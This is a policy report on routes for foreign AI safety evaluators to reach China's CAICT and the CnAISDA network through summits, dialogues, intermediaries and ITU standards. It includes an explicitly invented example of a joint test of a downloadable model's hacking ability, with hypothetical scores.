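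The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared just before the Paris summit of February 2025. Its eight members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and CCID, another research centre under MIIT. Its Chinese name uses the word for "network", which describes it better than "association". The Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, founded in September 2024, is not a member, so a foreign party should check which of the two has invited it.

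In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest called CnAISDA's emergence "a pivotal moment" for the governance of frontier AI in China, and expected domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to cause trouble. In an October 2025 follow-up, Elmgren and colleagues reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. They thought it had done little of substance about risks on a global scale.

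CnAISDA's authority is mostly diplomatic. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, said publicly that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Sheehan heard that CnAISDA is under the NDRC, but is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its members. It can invite foreign institutes and speak to them on China's behalf, but the member running any test would have to agree to it.

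A letter to CnAISDA will probably reach Tsinghua before it reaches CAICT, because the association uses a university address and phone number. CnAISDA's best-known spokesperson is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Its website also lists Wei Kai of CAICT among its leaders, and Wei is the better person to ask about benchmarks.

### The summits

CAICT was not prominent at the early AI safety summits. A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation of academics to Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed the summit's declaration. Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China did not join the countries that committed to building the network of AI safety institutes. Neither Sheehan nor DigiChina mentions CAICT as a participant in either summit.

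CAICT took part in CnAISDA's launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025. More than 60 AI experts attended, including people from Carnegie, Brookings, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, listed China's AI plans and standards, the companies' safety commitments and the AI Safety Benchmark, according to the summary of speeches in I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

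Two foreign speakers spoke about subjects closer to frontier risk. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said powerful systems should pass rigorous safety evaluations before deployment, as drugs do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, argued that preventing loss of control depends on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology, and that a global network of safety institutes would be key. Their arguments would have been a good starting point for a joint test, but I-AIIG reports no plan for one, and the event's lasting result was CnAISDA.

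Tsinghua has since remained the more visible participant. According to a headline on I-AIIG's website, its staff attended working-group meetings and side events in India for the 2026 AI Impact Summit.

### The World AI Conference

The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July, offers more chances to meet CAICT. In 2025 CnAISDA organised a three-hour session there on development and safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist David Patterson took part alongside Yu Xiaohui, then CAICT's president, who released the revised company commitments there. Yu has since become a vice minister of MIIT, so any foreign participants who got to know Yu at the session now have a contact at the ministry.

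The conference also issued an action plan that called for shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing, meaning tests whose results institutions in other countries would accept. Concordia AI points out that the plan did not identify the government bodies that would carry it out.

CnAISDA returned to the subject on 18 July 2026 with a closed-door evening session on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. They discussed evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards, and the role of safety institutes.

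All of this is CAICT's field, but the named speakers came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua presented its work on automated evaluation of frontier models and called for open methods and reproducible tests. CAICT staff may well have attended, but a foreign evaluator that wants to discuss CAICT's benchmark at a CnAISDA meeting should ask for CAICT by name. I-AIIG mentions no joint text or test from the evening, only that CnAISDA intends to strengthen exchanges with safety institutes abroad.

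Two days earlier, China had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). There is no sign yet that this intergovernmental organisation offers evaluators a way to reach CAICT.

### Unofficial dialogues

In unofficial dialogues, experts exchange views without negotiating for their governments. The best-known series on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met in Shanghai in July 2025. The participants agreed the "Shanghai Consensus", which calls for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify. Yao, Fu, Hinton, Bengio and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed it. Concordia AI's list of notable signatories includes nobody from CAICT.

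A smaller meeting on 6 March 2026 was more relevant to evaluators. Fynn Heide and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation, visited I-AIIG in Beijing with colleagues. Experts from CnAISDA and CAICT joined them, according to I-AIIG (2026). The visitors presented research on designing international agreements about extreme AI risks and checking that countries comply. Xu Peng, a CAICT engineer, spoke about governance and safety practices in industry.

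I-AIIG reports no text or shared test from that meeting either. Still, an engineer is more likely than a vice president to know how CAICT scores answers, and a small meeting is a better place to ask. An evaluator could follow up with a technical question that an engineer could answer in an hour, such as how the benchmark treats a refusal with a good explanation.

The World Internet Conference (WIC), which CAC hosts in Wuzhen, is another possible route to CAICT. WIC's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists CAICT alongside Alibaba and the Cloud Security Alliance, an international industry group. It also names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI and existential risk at Cambridge. The list is weak evidence that they have worked together, but the programme may suit an evaluator that also wants CAC's attention.

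### Concordia AI as an intermediary

*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by a Concordia AI staff member, describes the organisation as "a Beijing based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance". In March 2024 Concordia AI and CAICT jointly asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier risk, including model evaluations, red-teaming and security controls. This is the clearest documented case of CAICT working with a specialist safety organisation. The request may have helped shape CAICT's later collection of examples from companies that had signed the AI Safety Commitments.

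During the 2025 Shanghai conference, Concordia AI also held a workshop with Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes on early warning and crisis coordination. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what was said but may not identify speakers or other attendees, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAICT attended.

An intermediary can explain why an earlier proposal failed, find the right department and translate technical terms consistently. Its existing relationships may also influence whom it recommends. Concordia AI wrote its frontier risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it may suggest that laboratory, often with good reason, for a test of dangerous capabilities.

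### Standards work at the ITU

The ITU is a more formal route and doesn't require an invitation from Tsinghua. At the time of the Paris summit, Wei Liang was a vice chair of Study Group 17, which works on security standards. Companies and universities can join the ITU's standards work, so a foreign evaluator could take part directly or through a member.

A narrow proposal would have the best chance of being accepted. For example, an evaluator could suggest a common form for reporting safety tests, with fields for the model version, its settings, the number of attempts and how refusals were treated. CAICT and a foreign institute could both use it without agreeing on which answers are harmful.

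CAICT's known ITU work, such as its draft standard for testing robots, includes no project with a foreign safety evaluator on frontier risk.

### A hypothetical joint test

In this invented example, a European non-profit wants to test how well "Model M", a Chinese model with downloadable weights, can break into computer systems when it works as an agent. The non-profit asks CAICT to run the same test and compare results.

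In a November 2023 paper on governing large models, CAICT recommended that experts from different countries explore testing methods together, while respecting each other's cultural diversity and "political security". A European evaluator should therefore leave questions about Chinese politics out of a joint test. Chinese and European governments both worry about cyberattacks, so a test of hacking ability is much easier to agree on.

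#### Who must agree

The two testers may not need the developer's permission to test Model M if its licence allows testing. But CAICT would probably want the developer's consent before it published a named result with a foreign partner. CAICT's leaders would have to approve the project and would probably consult MIIT. CnAISDA could make the introduction, but it has no evident power to approve or block the test.

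The evaluator also has to check its own country's laws. An American partner would need to be particularly careful if BAAI joined the project, because BAAI is on the US Entity List. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its exact limits are unclear for technical work on AI.

#### What CAICT can decide alone

CAICT can probably choose its own tasks, staff and computers, and decide whether to publish anonymous scores, which it has often published before. It also houses an MIIT "key laboratory" for AI evaluation, which would probably do the technical work. CAICT cannot make the developer cooperate or promise that a regulator will act on the findings, and it is unlikely to keep the results from MIIT, its own ministry.

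#### What the developer must supply

An evaluator can run a basic test using only the weights the developer has already released. A better test would also use the developer's recommended settings, the exact version number and a contact who can explain odd behaviour. The developer would have to provide much more for tests of an unreleased version or of the filters around its own online service. CAICT and Ant Group's joint test of DeepSeek's R1 is a useful domestic precedent, and ChinAI's account of it mentions no role for DeepSeek.

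#### Running the test

Suppose the partners agree on 200 tasks, each a small simulated network with a hidden flaw. They both use Inspect, evaluation software from the British AI safety institute that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used. Each partner runs the tasks separately and seals its results before they compare them, so neither can adjust its scores to match the other's. These are the invented results:

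| | CAICT: Model M succeeded | CAICT: Model M failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: Model M succeeded | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Evaluator: Model M failed | 6 | 134 | 140 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The evaluator reports a success rate of 30 percent and CAICT reports 22 percent. The two laboratories agree on 172 of the 200 tasks, or 86 percent. For a test of ability, the most important result is that Model M completed 66 tasks, or 33 percent, for at least one of them. If either laboratory can get the model to break into a network, a criminal may be able to do the same, so 33 percent is a better estimate of the danger than either laboratory's own score.

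The partners then exchange logs for the 28 disputed tasks. They may find that the evaluator gave the model three attempts at each task while CAICT gave it one. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three. The different limits on attempts could therefore explain much of the gap, even though both partners worked carefully. A future standard could usefully specify how many attempts to allow.

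#### Who sees the results

The contract should settle what the partners will publish, and when, before anyone runs the model. A reasonable plan would give the developer 60 days to study the findings. The partners would then publish the model version, the methods and the total scores, but withhold the steps that Model M used to break in. If they also found a flaw in the developer's own software, China's vulnerability rules might require a much faster report to MIIT.

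The hardest clause to negotiate would be the right to publish if the partners disagree. The evaluator should insist on being free to publish its own half, because it could have downloaded the model and run the test without CAICT. If CAICT refuses to name the model, the partners could still publish a paper on their methods and rate of agreement. That would help other evaluators but do little for a company deciding whether to use Model M.

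### Which contact suits which job?

The same evaluator could also go to the developer, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or a ministry. Each can offer something that CAICT cannot:

| Contact | Best reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | It can spread a method through Chinese industry and explain it to MIIT | It has published little frontier testing and often withholds names |
| The developer | It can open an unreleased model to testers and fix what they find | It has a commercial interest in the result |
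| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its frontier-risk tests resemble those of foreign institutes | It also develops models and cannot bind other companies |
| A ministry or CAC | It can change rules or act on a danger | An outside evaluator usually needs its own government's help to reach it |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the better first choice for testing dangerous capabilities. Its SALAD-Bench covers manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In 2025 the laboratory checked whether 18 Chinese and foreign models had crossed its warning levels or red lines. Elmgren and colleagues quote Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the findings showed closer agreement with British and American work in both subject and method, but they still consider Chinese work in this area far less mature.

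Only the developer can give testers a model before release, when a serious finding can still delay the launch. CAICT could ask several developers to follow the same procedure, but it would have to persuade them. An evaluator interested in a single model may get an answer faster by writing to its developer's safety team.

TC260 is a better choice than CAICT for influencing compulsory tests, while CAICT is more useful for industry standards.

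Governments have their own channels. Britain and China held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, chaired it with a British foreign ministry official. A British government institute can pass a proposal to its own delegation, but a private evaluator would first have to convince a government department.

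China and the United States have also resumed official talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade talks in September. They had also met on AI in 2024, when China's delegation included both MIIT and CAC. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit later in September, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Brookings' event announcement *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) calls it an "emergency incident communication channel".

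If a joint test revealed an immediate danger, such as a model already attacking foreign networks, that channel would be better than an email to CAICT. It would be poorly suited to engineering questions, such as how many attempts a model should get.

### Do state ties help or hinder?

CAICT's ties to the state are its main attraction for an evaluator that wants to inform the Chinese government. CAICT's experts often publish articles that set out MIIT's views, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. An explanation of a foreign test could therefore reach the ministry through them without a formal agreement between governments.

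Sheehan's view of international cooperation supports this approach. He expects the most important safety measures to be those each country takes domestically for its own reasons, but thinks contact can still help countries warn each other about risks and share testing methods. CAICT can do this without the power to sign a treaty because it has engineers who understand the test and colleagues who write standards.

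But the message may go no further than MIIT. Authority is split, as Asia Society describes, so a foreign evaluator that has convinced CAICT may have to make the same case to TC260, CAC and the NDRC.

The objection about candour is also serious. I-AIIG's summary of the Paris event presents Wei Liang's speech as a list of Chinese achievements and mentions no unsolved safety problems. A summit speech is an unfair test of candour, since most officials everywhere talk this way in public. Still, a CAICT employee who thought a ministry policy was dangerous would take a considerable personal risk by telling a foreign organisation.

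Company staff may have similar worries. Luong and Arnold found that Chinese industry alliances help officials bring Communist Party committees into the governance of private member companies. Their example is an alliance in Guangzhou, and AIIA may not do the same, but it suggests that a company's engineer may be more careful at an alliance meeting than over dinner.

Institutions with state ties can still produce independent findings, and the British and American institutes are also part of their governments. A better test is whether an institution can publish results that its own government or industry dislikes. CAICT partly passes, because it published poor safety grades for Chinese code models but withheld most of the names. Cases of CAICT publicly criticising its own ministry are harder to find.

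Other laboratories can repeat a test of a downloadable model, so nobody has to take CAICT's word for the result. But an evaluator that asks about an unreleased model or an accident inside a Chinese company may have only CAICT's account.

On balance, CAICT's ties help more than they hinder when it comes to sharing methods and warnings, but they are a good reason not to make it the only judge of a Chinese model. Evaluators should ask its engineers for logs, test settings and examples of failed answers before asking for their opinions, because an engineer can send the log of a failed test without criticising anyone.
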